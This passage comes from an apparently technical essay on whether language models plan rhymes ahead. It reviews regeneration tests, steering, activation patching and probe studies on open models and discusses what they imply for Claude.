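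Verbs can give an earlier sign of planning than articles, because several words may separate a verb from the noun it agrees with. Hanna and Ameisen also tested sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The two largest models always chose "is" correctly, while the smallest models got the number right but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B a similar question about lost keys, to which the answer was 3. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1". The steering had therefore changed the planned number as well as the verb, at least on this question, but it worked much less well on most of the others.

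In a couplet, the first line could be "He fell asleep beneath the tree" or "He fell asleep beneath the trees", with an instruction to begin the second line "And there". Most nouns that rhyme with "tree" are singular, such as "bee" and "key", while many that rhyme with "trees" are plural. If the rhyme influences Claude early, Claude should write "And there were" more often when the first line ends in "trees". The plural "trees" might encourage other plurals even without rhyme, so the experimenter needs to measure that shift in unrhymed lines and subtract it. The effect will probably be small, since Claude can write "And there was such a hum of bees". But the verb is the third word of the line, so a rhyme chosen near the end could not have affected it.

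## Deleting the first line to see whether the second still leads to the rhyme

Articles and verbs are small clues to a planned rhyme. A broader test uses every word of the couplet's second line except the last. If Claude builds that line towards its rhyme, those words should still lead to the rhyme word after an experimenter deletes the first line, the only place where the required sound appeared.

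Maar and colleagues devised this regeneration test for open models. In one of their couplets, the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model continue from "enduring every". They count a hit if the model produces "trick" again or another word that rhymes with "brick". Because the prompt no longer contains the word to rhyme with, a hit rate above chance must come from the remaining words of the second line.

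### The test on open models

The researchers chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to prepare their steering experiments and kept 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, for a total of 1,000 couplets per family and 10,000 per model. The model then supplied a new last word for each second line, including those that had failed to rhyme. Keeping the failures avoids the selection bias described earlier, since even a model that only improvised would score above chance on its successful lines.

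To set the chance level, Maar and colleagues averaged how often the new word fell into each of the nine other families. All 23 models beat their own chance level, including the smallest, which has one billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, and versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than base versions. Rhyming itself did not always improve with size, since the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly more often than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B.

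Each model's 10,000 lines come from only 200 first lines, so with the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, they are equivalent to about 637 independent lines. That is plenty for a model's overall score, but each family has the equivalent of only about 64.

It is harder to say why the larger and tuned models did better. Part of the reason may be that they rhyme more often, since the regeneration score rises with rhyming ability. Imagine two models whose lines lead back to the right family 40% of the time if they originally rhymed and 5% of the time if they did not. If one model rhymes 90% of its lines and the other 50%, their scores are

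0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 36.5%

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%

although their successful lines prepare the rhyme equally well. An experimenter can check for this by also reporting the two kinds of line separately.

Another complication is that the same model writes the line and fills the gap. A tuned model tends to concentrate its probability on a few words, so it may reproduce its own ending more often for reasons unrelated to rhyme. Using one fixed model to fill the gaps in all the lines would remove this difference.

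Model families differ in how they split words into tokens, but Maar and colleagues ruled this out as an explanation. In Gemma 2, 72% of the rhyme words in the dataset are single tokens, compared with 51% in Llama 3 and Qwen3. When they kept only the test lines whose last word is a single token in every model, the results barely changed.

They also blocked parts of the first line from Gemma 3 27B's attention while it wrote the second. The model did badly when both the last word and the newline were blocked, but well when only one was. Its regeneration score was highest with neither blocked. The rest of the first line was visible throughout, so the couplet's general subject was not enough to produce the high scores.

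### Running it on Claude

The test needs no prefill and no access to Claude's internal activity, so it also works on newer models, provided the experimenter can switch off reasoning while they write. The steps are:

1. Give Claude new first lines and ask for a second line to each.
2. Delete the first line, the last word of the second and any closing punctuation.
3. In a new conversation, ask for the one word that best completes the text, without mentioning poetry or rhyme.
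4. Record whether the new word is the original one, another word in its rhyme family or neither.

The test needs a new conversation because Claude could still read the first line in the old one. The reasoning setting matters less at the third step, which only tests what the words suggest, but it should be the same for every line.

Claude may offer a popular rhyme word such as "night" because it recognises the fragment as verse. This would raise the number of accidental hits in every condition, so it matters little if the experimenter compares conditions.

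A more serious problem is that Claude has the same habits when it guesses the missing word as when it wrote the line. It may complete "enduring every" with a word that few other writers would choose, because it tends to use that phrase. An open model's guesses are more independent. It may miss some of the ways Claude set up the rhyme, but if it also finds the rhyme, the line's words lead there for more than one model. A base model is the natural choice because it continues a text without needing an instruction.

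An open model also gives the probability of every possible next token. The experimenter can add up the probabilities of all the words w in a rhyme family,

P(family | line) = Σ P(w | line)

and get a score for each line without sampling. For a word that the model splits into pieces, the probabilities multiply. Gemma 2 writes "glare" as "g" and "lare", so the probability of "glare" is that of "g" times that of "lare" after "g". The program should also check that the word ends there, or "nightfall" will count towards "night".

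Common words have high probabilities almost everywhere, which can make a line seem better prepared than it is. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, show how easily frequency can mislead. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, is a common measure of how well a word fits its context. Across eight sizes of the open model Pythia, word frequency predicted people's ratings of how novel a metaphor was better than surprisal did. For rhymes, the remedy is to compare a word with itself:

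gain = log₂ [P(word | this line) / average P(word | lines written for other rhymes)]

A gain of 3 bits means the line makes the word eight times as likely as usual, whether the word is common or rare.

### What points to "rabbit"

The carrot couplet shows why probabilities are useful. With the first line deleted, the guesser sees "His hunger was like a starving". The next word should name something to compare the hunger to, and "starving" narrows the choice to a living creature. Nothing in the line favours a rabbit over other animals. "Wolf" is a more natural ending, and "dog" or "lion" would also fit.

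The line would therefore probably fail the test, although the steering experiments are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned it. Suppose the guesser gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.5% here and 0.001% after "His hunger was a powerful". The gain between the two is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, so the wording has made "rabbit" far more likely. But 100 sampled endings would contain no "rabbit" at all about 61% of the time, and the experimenter would record a miss. (A later Claude might score a hit instead, by remembering the published line.)

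The experimenter can change the words one at a time to find out which ones matter. Replacing "starving" with "raging" should make "fire" and "storm" the likely endings and almost eliminate "rabbit". Replacing "hunger" with "temper" would probably matter less, because "starving" already suggests an animal.

With "grab it" deleted, all of this evidence comes from meaning and grammar. The experimenter still needs to know why Claude chose words that suit an animal, because either the rhyme or the carrot could have led it to them. As a first check, the experimenter can put a plain sentence such as "He wanted the carrot" before the fragment. If "rabbit" then becomes one of the most likely endings, the topic can supply most of the information missing from the fragment, and the couplet is a poor test of rhyme.

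### Separating the rhyme from the subject

A line about a lantern may lead to "night" whether or not it has to rhyme with "light". The best control is again a set of unrhymed second lines written for the same first lines, also with their last words deleted. Any hits in those lines come from the subject or from luck.

Another control is to compare couplets on the same topic with different rhymes. The invented results below are for 100 topics, each with one first line that ends in the sound of "light" and one that ends in the sound of "glow". Half of the unrhymed lines follow a "light" first line, and half follow a "glow" first line.

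| Required rhyme | New word rhymes with "light" | New word rhymes with "glow" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "light" | 46 | 6 | 48 |
| "glow" | 14 | 31 | 55 |
| None | 18 | 9 | 73 |

Maar and colleagues measure against chance by comparing numbers within a row, which puts the lines for "light" 46 − 6 = 40 points above chance and the lines for "glow" 31 − 14 = 17 points above. This exaggerates the difference between the two families, because "light" words turn up by accident more often. Comparing down each column gives 46 − 14 = 32 points for "light" and 31 − 6 = 25 for "glow". Both methods average 28.5 points, so the researchers' chance level is fair for a model's overall score but can mislead about a single family.

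The unrhymed lines are a better baseline than either. A line that leads strongly to "glow" cannot also lead to "light", so lines written for another rhyme contain too few accidental hits. The gains over the unrhymed lines are 28 and 22 points. The 95% interval for the first gain is about 16 to 40 points, so the rhyme clearly affected the wording in this example.

Lines that end in stock phrases need a separate check. In some couplets by Qwen3 14B, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found features promoting "night" that were active before the model wrote "in the night". The study treats these features as possible planning for a short phrase, not a whole line. A line with such an ending could score well even if Claude had chosen the rhyme only three words earlier.

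The experimenter can test how far back the preparation reaches by showing the guesser only the last few words of each fragment. In an example from *Where's the Plan?*, "She felt a sudden sense of fright" leads to "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Given only "would end the", a guesser might well say "war" or "pain". Adding "dawn" makes "night" the obvious answer, so the preparation starts at least four words before the rhyme. If the guesser does as well with the last three words as with the whole fragment, the line is weak evidence of earlier preparation.

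The experimenter should also count guesses of the original word separately from guesses that only rhyme with it. The guesser should mostly return the original word if Claude plans that particular word, but spread its guesses over several rhyming words if Claude plans only the sound. The difference will be unclear for pairs such as "light" and "bright", which suit many of the same lines.

### What a high rate would mean

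A high rate shows that the line suits its ending. The word-by-word writer described earlier, if trained on verse, would achieve it too.

Even a model that only improvises its rhymes could beat chance by choosing where to end the line. It could write about a lantern without considering the rhyme, check at every word whether something rhyming with "light" would fit next, and end the line with the first such word that does. The deleted word would then always come from a place where a "light" rhyme fits naturally, even though the rhyme had affected only the length of the line and not the words that remain. Unrhymed lines do not control for this because they end for other reasons.

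If Claude has to write exactly eight words in every condition, an improviser cannot wait for a good opportunity to rhyme, so its lines should lead to the rhyme no more often than unrhymed ones. The experimenter should report how often Claude obeys the limit and keep the lines that break it, because discarding them could bring the problem of waiting back. Maar and colleagues set no such limit, so their scores could include some of this effect. That may partly explain why even the smallest models beat chance, even though Jacopin concluded from steering experiments that open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters choose the rhyme only as they write it.

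A high rate also doesn't show that Claude had settled on a word. A model could keep using the first line as it wrote, choosing each word to suit "brick" without planning to end on "trick", and the finished line would still pass the test.

A low rate is also ambiguous for a single couplet, as the starving rabbit shows. It is more informative across a hundred couplets scored with an open model's probabilities. If the rhymed lines made their endings no more likely than the unrhymed lines did, that would be good evidence that Claude does not shape its lines to suit the rhyme, though it could still have chosen the last word in advance.

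## What experiments inside open models found

Researchers who see only a model's text have to infer a plan from the finished line. With an open model, they can change the internal activity at one token and see whether the rhyme changes, as Anthropic's team did with Claude. Most of this work concerns two tokens, the last word of the first line and the newline after it. In nearly every model, changing the activity at the last word changes the rhyme, but researchers disagree about whether this effect involves planning. Anthropic reported that the newline controls the rhyme in Claude, but very few open models show the same effect.

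### Steering at the last word

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method than Anthropic's, without a transcoder. To push a model from one rhyme family to another, they recorded its activity at the same token in 85 first lines from each family and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new family − average for the old family)

Averaging over many lines should cancel most of what the lines are about and leave what their rhymes have in common. The team added the resulting vector to the model's activity at a single token of a new first line, then let the model write the second line normally. They tested 20 pairs of rhyme families on 23 models, with 1,000 couplets per pair. For each model they tried every layer and both tokens and kept the combination that worked best, so the reported rates may be slightly inflated.

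Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. The new rhyme usually appeared about as often as the correct rhyme does without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway.

In one example, the first line was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations differ from the word after "above", several words before the rhyme.

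The team then ran the regeneration test on the steered lines. The model filled the gap in these lines with a word from the new rhyme family nearly as often as it filled the gap in unsteered lines with a word from their original family. In Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were also close for individual families. Steering had therefore changed the middle of the line as well as its ending.

Unlike the unsteered scores, this result can't be explained by the subject of the first line, because the wording of that line stayed the same when the second line led to a different rhyme. The steering vector could still carry some meaning as well as sound, since "light", "night" and "bright" are related in both.

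### A changed plan or a changed input

The model gets the sound it has to match from the last word of the first line. Adding the difference in activations between "light" lines and "wing" lines at the word "wing" may just make the model treat the line as if it had ended in "light". A model that looked back for the sound only when it needed a rhyme would then rhyme with "light" too. Retyping the first line to end in "light" would have the same effect, and that wouldn't be evidence of a plan.

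Maar and colleagues argue that changing an early position could not predictably change the ending unless that position held a representation of the ending. This argument is reasonable for most positions but not for the last word, which determines the rhyme whether or not the model has planned ahead. They also found that steering at the last word typically works in the lower layers, where a model is still processing its input. This finding fits a change to the input at least as well as a change to a plan.

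The regeneration scores are better evidence because they concern the words before the rhyme. They show that the required rhyme influenced those words, but not that the model had already chosen an ending when it read "wing". As with the unsteered scores, the lack of a fixed line length may explain some of the hits.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models mostly retrieve the rhyme sound late in the second line. They used transcoders to trace how each model produced the rhyme word in up to 100 successful couplets. The larger models show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention back to the first line's last word. The model then retrieves features for that word's sound, which promote a rhyming word.

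In one couplet, Qwen3 14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". "Laid" rhymes, but the correct verb is "lay". A model that hadn't planned its rhyme might sacrifice grammar in this way.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the mechanism by amplifying and suppressing the features for an approaching line end. Amplifying them made every model except the smallest rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them made those models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

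They also tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they set the features for the old sound to −3 times their normal value and those for a new sound to 7 times theirs. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. That is a fair success rate, since Qwen3 14B normally rhymes only about 60% of the time.

To test whether steering had changed the line to lead into the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the model's original line, then had the steered model finish each one. If the steered line had been written for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it, but the new rhyme appeared about equally often after either line. In the larger models, steering did change the middle of the line more than random sampling would, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme fit noticeably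 better.

Both research teams tested Qwen3 8B and 14B but reached different conclusions, which may be because their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two half-lines, and the steering could hide a modest difference between them. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, and the steering with it, so even a slight bias in the wording, too weak to count as planning, could raise their score.

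In Qwen3, the rhyme most likely affects the last few words of a line but seldom the whole line. This would also fit the features that promote "night" before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified features of this kind in ordinary prose and checked whether the text was coherent, contained the target word and had changed to accommodate it. Even with Qwen3 14B, the text met these criteria in only about 10% of cases.

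### What models store at the newline

The newline is a fairer place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so the model has to compute or copy any rhyme information represented there. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline worked well only in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering there was slightly less effective than steering at the last word, but the regeneration scores were similar.

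In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui first checked whether they could predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activity at the newline alone. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In general text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each word is, but at the newline of a couplet they did far better.

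The signal also grew with model size. Probes at the newline beat those at the first token of the second line by 11 percentage points in Gemma 3 1B and 38 points in Gemma 3 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the newline probes had a clear advantage in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

To test whether the models relied on this information, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces the activity at one token with the activity from a run on another prompt. One prompt contained the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and another contained the same line ending in "fear". Replacing the newline's activity in the "fright" prompt with that from the "fear" prompt leaves the text unchanged, so if the model now rhymes with "fear", the newline's activity has overridden the word "fright" in the text.

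They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 lines per pair. The table shows how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
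| Gemma 3 27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B clearly used the activity at the newline. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe could detect the rhyme there, but replacing the activity made almost no difference.

The intervals in the table treat all 100 lines as independent, which makes them too narrow. For the intervals on single-layer patching, Ma and Rui resampled whole prompt pairs instead. Patching the newline in Gemma 3 27B worked best at layer 33, where the other rhyme appeared 63% of the time, with an interval of 48% to 78%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

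Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the researchers found the same difference between the three largest models when they repeated the comparison with steering vectors and a much larger set of prompts. Steering at Gemma's newline produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40.

The patching prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Patching therefore showed that the newline controlled the rhyme, but not whether it would also have changed the opening. Most of the evidence that Gemma prepares for the rhyme comes from Maar and colleagues, who had the models write the whole second line.

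### How the rhyme reaches the newline

In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the activity at the last word changes the rhyme until about layer 30, after which it has little effect and changing the newline works well instead. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, and the order of the layers explains it. If the model copies the rhyme to the newline at about layer 30, a later change to the last word comes too late to be copied, and an earlier change to the newline doesn't include the rhyme because the model hasn't copied it there yet.

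Attention layers do the copying, and each contains many heads that work in parallel and carry different information between tokens. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. The top five were in layers 28 and 30, and three of them attended almost exclusively to that word.

To isolate this route, the researchers replaced only the last word's activity and recorded what the five heads then added at the newline. When they inserted all five recordings into an otherwise unchanged run, the model produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the newline in the best layer. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did replacing any single head in the relevant layers, perhaps because the other heads still supplied the original rhyme.

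Maar and colleagues studied a later part of the process in Gemma 2 9B, where heads carry the rhyme into the second line. Two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, attended to both the last word and the newline. The team steered at the newline and compared the model's scores for the first tokens of two possible endings. For the line about enduring "every trick", the alternative ending was "sun and rain". The score difference moved from −2.6 without steering to 5.48 with it. When the researchers changed only the two heads, it reached 4.61, so these accounted for

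(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89%

of the effect. Across four couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%.

The two heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mattered only at certain points, usually towards the end. Gemma 2 9B therefore has the rhyme available from the start of the second line but uses it mostly late. In the four couplets, the steered and unsteered versions diverged between one and four words before the rhyme. A plan that shaped the whole line would make them diverge earlier.

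Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well with attention to the newline blocked, so the newline is not the only route, even in these two models. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information passes directly from the last word of the first line to the second line, which would explain why steering at the newline is slightly weaker.

### A stored sound or a stored word

Showing that a model copies a sound from one token to the next is a weaker result than Anthropic's, which found features for whole words, "rabbit" and "habit", active at the newline in Claude. Ma and Rui's patching test counted any word with the right sound, so a newline that represented only "must rhyme with fear" would pass it as well as one that represented a specific word.

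Some of the evidence from Gemma 2 9B does suggest that the model stores a sound. Maar and colleagues examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that, like a transcoder, breaks a model's activity down into features. One feature was active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, when the rhyme was no longer needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at the newline, which is consistent with steering having failed in that model.

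Features of this kind can also control the rhyme. Maar and colleagues took a first line ending in "weep". At the newline, they steered the model away from the feature for the sound of "weep" and toward the feature for "night". The second line rhymed with "night" in 832 of 1,000 samples.

Steering towards one particular word was harder. The researchers tried to make the models choose between "night" and "light" after a line ending in "tight", which rhymes with both. Steering at the newline changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The larger model therefore seems to have some preference for a particular word as well as a sound. The researchers had only a handful of suitable prompts for calculating the steering vectors, so weak results may be partly due to poor vectors.

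### Gemma 2 2B and the carrot couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for a feature that promoted "habit" before the model reached the end of the line. They counted this as planning only if suppressing the feature changed the next word, changed at least one other word before the rhyme and removed "habit" from the line.

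No feature passed. Those that promoted "habit" mattered only when "habit" was the next word, and seemed to combine cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". The same procedure did find planning in some of the model's computer code, so it can detect planning in this model. For example, when the model was about to write a comma in a sorting command, suppressing a feature for a later "1" made it close the bracket instead.

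Nainani and colleagues call improvisation a working hypothesis, which is appropriate for one couplet. Their definition of planning also excludes a plan for a sound, because it requires the feature to promote the specific word that appears later.

Jacopin ran a larger set of experiments on four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B. The first experiment used a four-line poem that stopped just before its final rhyme as the prompt. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme, injected one for another word and repeated this at every token. The intervention worked at only one position, almost always the last token of the prompt. Steering at the newline did not change the rhyme.

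Jacopin found that randomly chosen features also have their strongest effect just before the rhyme word, so an effect there is not evidence of a plan.

The failure at the newline is also weak evidence, because the same intervention failed at the last word of the third line, which the model has to rhyme with. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote as output. Such features may be unable to change a later rhyme, even at a token where the model reads the rhyme's sound.

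### Counting the changed rhymes

Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline, so the model had to write the whole last line. This matches Anthropic's experiment more closely. Across 36 runs and 8,640 lines, about half of them written under an injection, steering mostly changed the next word. In the most striking case, steering made Gemma 2 2B begin nearly every line with "Around". A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still made the required rhyme with "about".

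At first, steering also seemed to shift the rhyme slightly. In Gemma 2 2B, 21 of 720 unsteered lines ended with the sound of "around", compared with 38 of 720 when Jacopin suppressed the old features and injected the new one (p = 0.03). But a line that opened with "Around" and repeated the word at the end counted as a success, so Jacopin recounted the lines under stricter rules.

| Lines counted as having the new rhyme | Unsteered | Steered |
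|---|---|---|
| Any line ending with the sound of "around" | 21 | 38 |
| The same, unless the last word is "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| Only lines that do not contain "around" at all | 17 | 0 |

Excluding the repeated word reduces the difference to 17 against 23, which chance easily explains (p = 0.42). Jacopin did not plan the recount in advance, but it sensibly corrects an obvious flaw in the original rule.

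Jacopin also reads the strictest counts as a reversal, in which steering removes rhymes the model would otherwise have produced. This goes too far. Steering put "around" into 703 of the 720 lines, so only 17 remained that could count in the table's last row. The unsteered rate was 17 of 715, or about 2.4%. At that rate, the probability of finding no such rhyme among 17 lines is

(1 − 0.024)¹⁷ ≈ 66%

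The zero is therefore what one would expect even if steering had no effect on the rhyme.

The experiment could still have missed a small effect. Jacopin calculates that, with this model and transcoder, it would have reliably detected the new rhyme only if the rhyme had appeared in at least 6% of lines. In the two other large sets of runs, the limit was below 2%. All three limits are far below the 70% of cases in which Anthropic's injections changed Claude's ending.

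### Patching without a transcoder

Jacopin also tried patching, which, unlike steering, doesn't depend on having found the right features. The poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Replacing the newline's activity in every layer of Gemma 2 2B with that from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

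This is a more convincing negative result than the steering experiment's. Without patching, the model matched its own required rhyme in 357 of the 1,260 lines, or 28%. If the newline had fully controlled the rhyme, patching should have produced the other rhyme in roughly 350 lines. It did so in only 11. The newlines of the paired poems did differ inside the model, so they contained some information about the last word. As in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the model did not appear to use that information to choose the rhyme.

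The result covers only Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed on at most 8% of these prompts, too rarely for a useful test. Jacopin concludes that the experiments did not recover a plan at the newline, but explicitly does not claim that they refute one.

These experiments led to a correction of an earlier claim. The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) presented a similar spike as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note explaining that the effective position was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme, whereas Anthropic's was the newline. The result replicates Anthropic's only in that the intervention worked at a single position. Citing the first version as independent confirmation of a plan at the newline therefore relies on a claim that Jacopin has withdrawn.

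### Size, model family and method

Size alone cannot explain which models use the newline, since Gemma 2 9B does and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B does not. Within each Gemma family, though, size seems to matter. The effect appears in Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters but not at 12 billion, and in Gemma 2 at 9 billion but not at 2 billion. The threshold may therefore depend on the family, or on details of training that differ between these models.

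Tokenization is a possible cause, since Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine a comma and the following line break into one token, while Gemma 3 keeps them separate. But Gemma 3 12B tokenizes text the same way as the 27B model and doesn't use the newline. Many first lines in Maar and colleagues' study also ended without a comma, yet steering at the newline had little effect in Llama and Qwen.

Different methods mostly gave the same results when used to test the same model for the same thing. Steering vectors and patching both showed that Gemma 3 27B uses the newline and that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. The clearest conflict is over small models at the last word, where steering with an average difference changes the rhyme but steering with Jacopin's output features does not. The average difference is the better tool for that position because it includes whatever distinguishes one sound from another.

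Jacopin criticises Maar and colleagues for multiplying the steering vector by 1.5 in every model. Among the three models Jacopin measured, the longest vector was nearly 30 times the length of the shortest, so the same multiplier steered the models by very different amounts. This makes it risky to rank models by how well steering worked. It matters less for the basic result, because each vector's length reflects how far apart two rhyme families normally are in that model.

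Jacopin's attempt to repeat the method cut Llama 3.2 3B's rhyming rate from 60% to 30%. This result is hard to compare with that of Maar and colleagues, who searched every layer and measured whether a new rhyme appeared. Jacopin used a fixed layer about 80% of the way through the model and measured the loss of the old rhyme.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "planning". Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with one billion parameters plan, because changing the last word's activity changes the rhyme and some of the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen require the earlier words to suit the ending, and Jacopin looks for Anthropic's mechanism at the newline. A small model could meet the loosest of these standards and fail the others even if all the measurements are correct.

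### What follows for Claude

The results from the two Gemma models make Anthropic's account more credible. They show that a language model can come to rely on the newline to produce a rhyme, and researchers outside Anthropic found this with simpler tools. The failures in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters are weak evidence against the account, because a mechanism that appears between 2 and 9 billion parameters in one family could easily be absent from small models and present in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

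Other Claude models may not use the newline. Llama 3.1 70B writes rhyming couplets without relying on it, so we can't reliably tell from a model's size or rhyming skill whether it uses the newline. The open models also provide less evidence for the most specific part of Anthropic's claim, that the newline represents particular words.

Maar and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not analyse activity on the last word of the first line, although Claude's attribution graph starts there. Anthropic found that steering worked only at the newline, but it was steering features for whole words, such as "rabbit" and "green". Changing the sound represented at "grab it" might also have changed Claude's rhyme, as it does in Gemma 3 27B. If so, the newline could be an intermediate step between the last word and the rhyme, rather than the only place where Claude represents the rhyme.

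## Trying the text tests on models whose internals are known

An experimenter can try a text test on open models, where patching and steering have already shown which tokens control the rhyme, before using it on Claude. If models with different mechanisms get the same score, the experimenter can't tell from that score which mechanism Claude uses.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), which studies whether models represent the options they do not choose, proves a simple version of this point. If two cases have different correct answers, but a method for telling them apart receives identical information about both, it must give the same answer for both. Its accuracy over many such pairs therefore cannot exceed 50%. Here the two cases are a model that relies on the newline and a model that doesn't, and the information is their identical test score.

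*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on model cognition relies mostly on behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's answers, and that this evidence remains indirect even when researchers vary the test. Trying a test on models with known internals shows which internal differences the test can detect, though its evidence is still indirect.

The regeneration test fails this check if the experimenter asks only whether a model beats chance. All 23 models in the study by Maar and colleagues beat chance, but steering at the newline worked well in only four of them, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

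The size of the score might still be informative. Maar and colleagues saw better planning scores in the models that use the newline, but they leave open whether the newline is the reason. Rhyming ability also raises the score, so an experimenter has to separate its effect from any effect of the newline.

### Which models to use

Gemma 3 27B is the natural starting point because its rhymes depend on the newline. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B also write couplets but don't rely on the newline, and Gemma 2 2B adds a small model that seems to improvise. The published studies cover some of these four models better than others.

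| Model | Newline drives the rhyme | Regeneration score | Version behind the internal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Above chance | Base and chat, for steering |
| Qwen3 32B | No | Above chance | Chat, the only version released |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Not measured | Not stated |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Unclear | Base for patching, chat for the carrot couplet |

Maar's funding proposal on Manifund, a project-funding platform, listed 24 models. The list included Llama 3.3 70B but not Llama 3.1 70B or Gemma 2 2B. The finished study tested 23 models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. Removing the two 70-billion-parameter versions and a base version of Qwen3 32B that was never released leaves 21 of the planned models, so the study must have added at least two. Gemma 2 2B could be one of them.

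In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen traced rhyming circuits only in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They tested only the answers of the 32-billion version, so their finding that Qwen3 retrieves the rhyme late may not extend to it. Qwen3 14B would be a useful addition because it has been studied with patching, regeneration and circuit tracing. Gemma 3 12B would also be useful because it shares a tokenizer with the 27B model but, unlike the 27B model, does not rely on the newline. Gemma 2 9B would add a second model that relies on the newline.

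Claude is trained to follow instructions, so the chat versions are the fairer comparison. Tuning can affect planning as well as conversational style. On the coding problems Nainani and colleagues studied, the base version of Gemma 2 2B reliably solved the problems where the chat version improvised, but did worse on the ones that involved planning.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B is still worth running. Both versions use the newline, so a gap between their text scores probably has another cause. A gap of the same size between Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B would be poor evidence that the test had detected use of the newline.

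### Matching the models on rhyming

Rhyming ability affects more than the regeneration score. All the planning measures that Maar and colleagues used rose with it. When they kept only prompts on which a model rhymed reliably, the measures agreed less with one another, especially the measure of how early steering changed the line.

Suppose one model rhymes 90% of its lines and another 60%, and transplanted openings lower these rates to 72% and 48%. Both models lose a fifth of their rhymes, but the drops are 18 and 12 percentage points, so the models appear to differ only when the drop is measured in points. If the models start from the same rate, the experimenter doesn't have to choose between points and proportions.

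To match the models on how often they rhyme, the experimenter samples ordinary second lines from every model and keeps the first lines that each model rhymes at least 80% of the time. The average rhyme rate should also be similar across models. Some first lines will pass the threshold by luck, so the tests need freshly sampled second lines. The experimenter selects only first lines, so second lines that fail to rhyme stay in the data.

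This procedure favours easy rhymes, which an improviser also handles well, so the experimenter should check that some rarer ones remain. Gemma 2 2B may not reach 80% on enough lines, since its base version rhymed only 20% to 42% of the time on the poems Jacopin used for patching. Jacopin found that a few lines of rhyming verse in the prompt could raise a base model's rate from 0% to 78%. If Gemma 2 2B still falls short with such a prompt, the experimenter can compare it with Gemma 3 27B separately, on easier couplets.

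### The procedure and the rule

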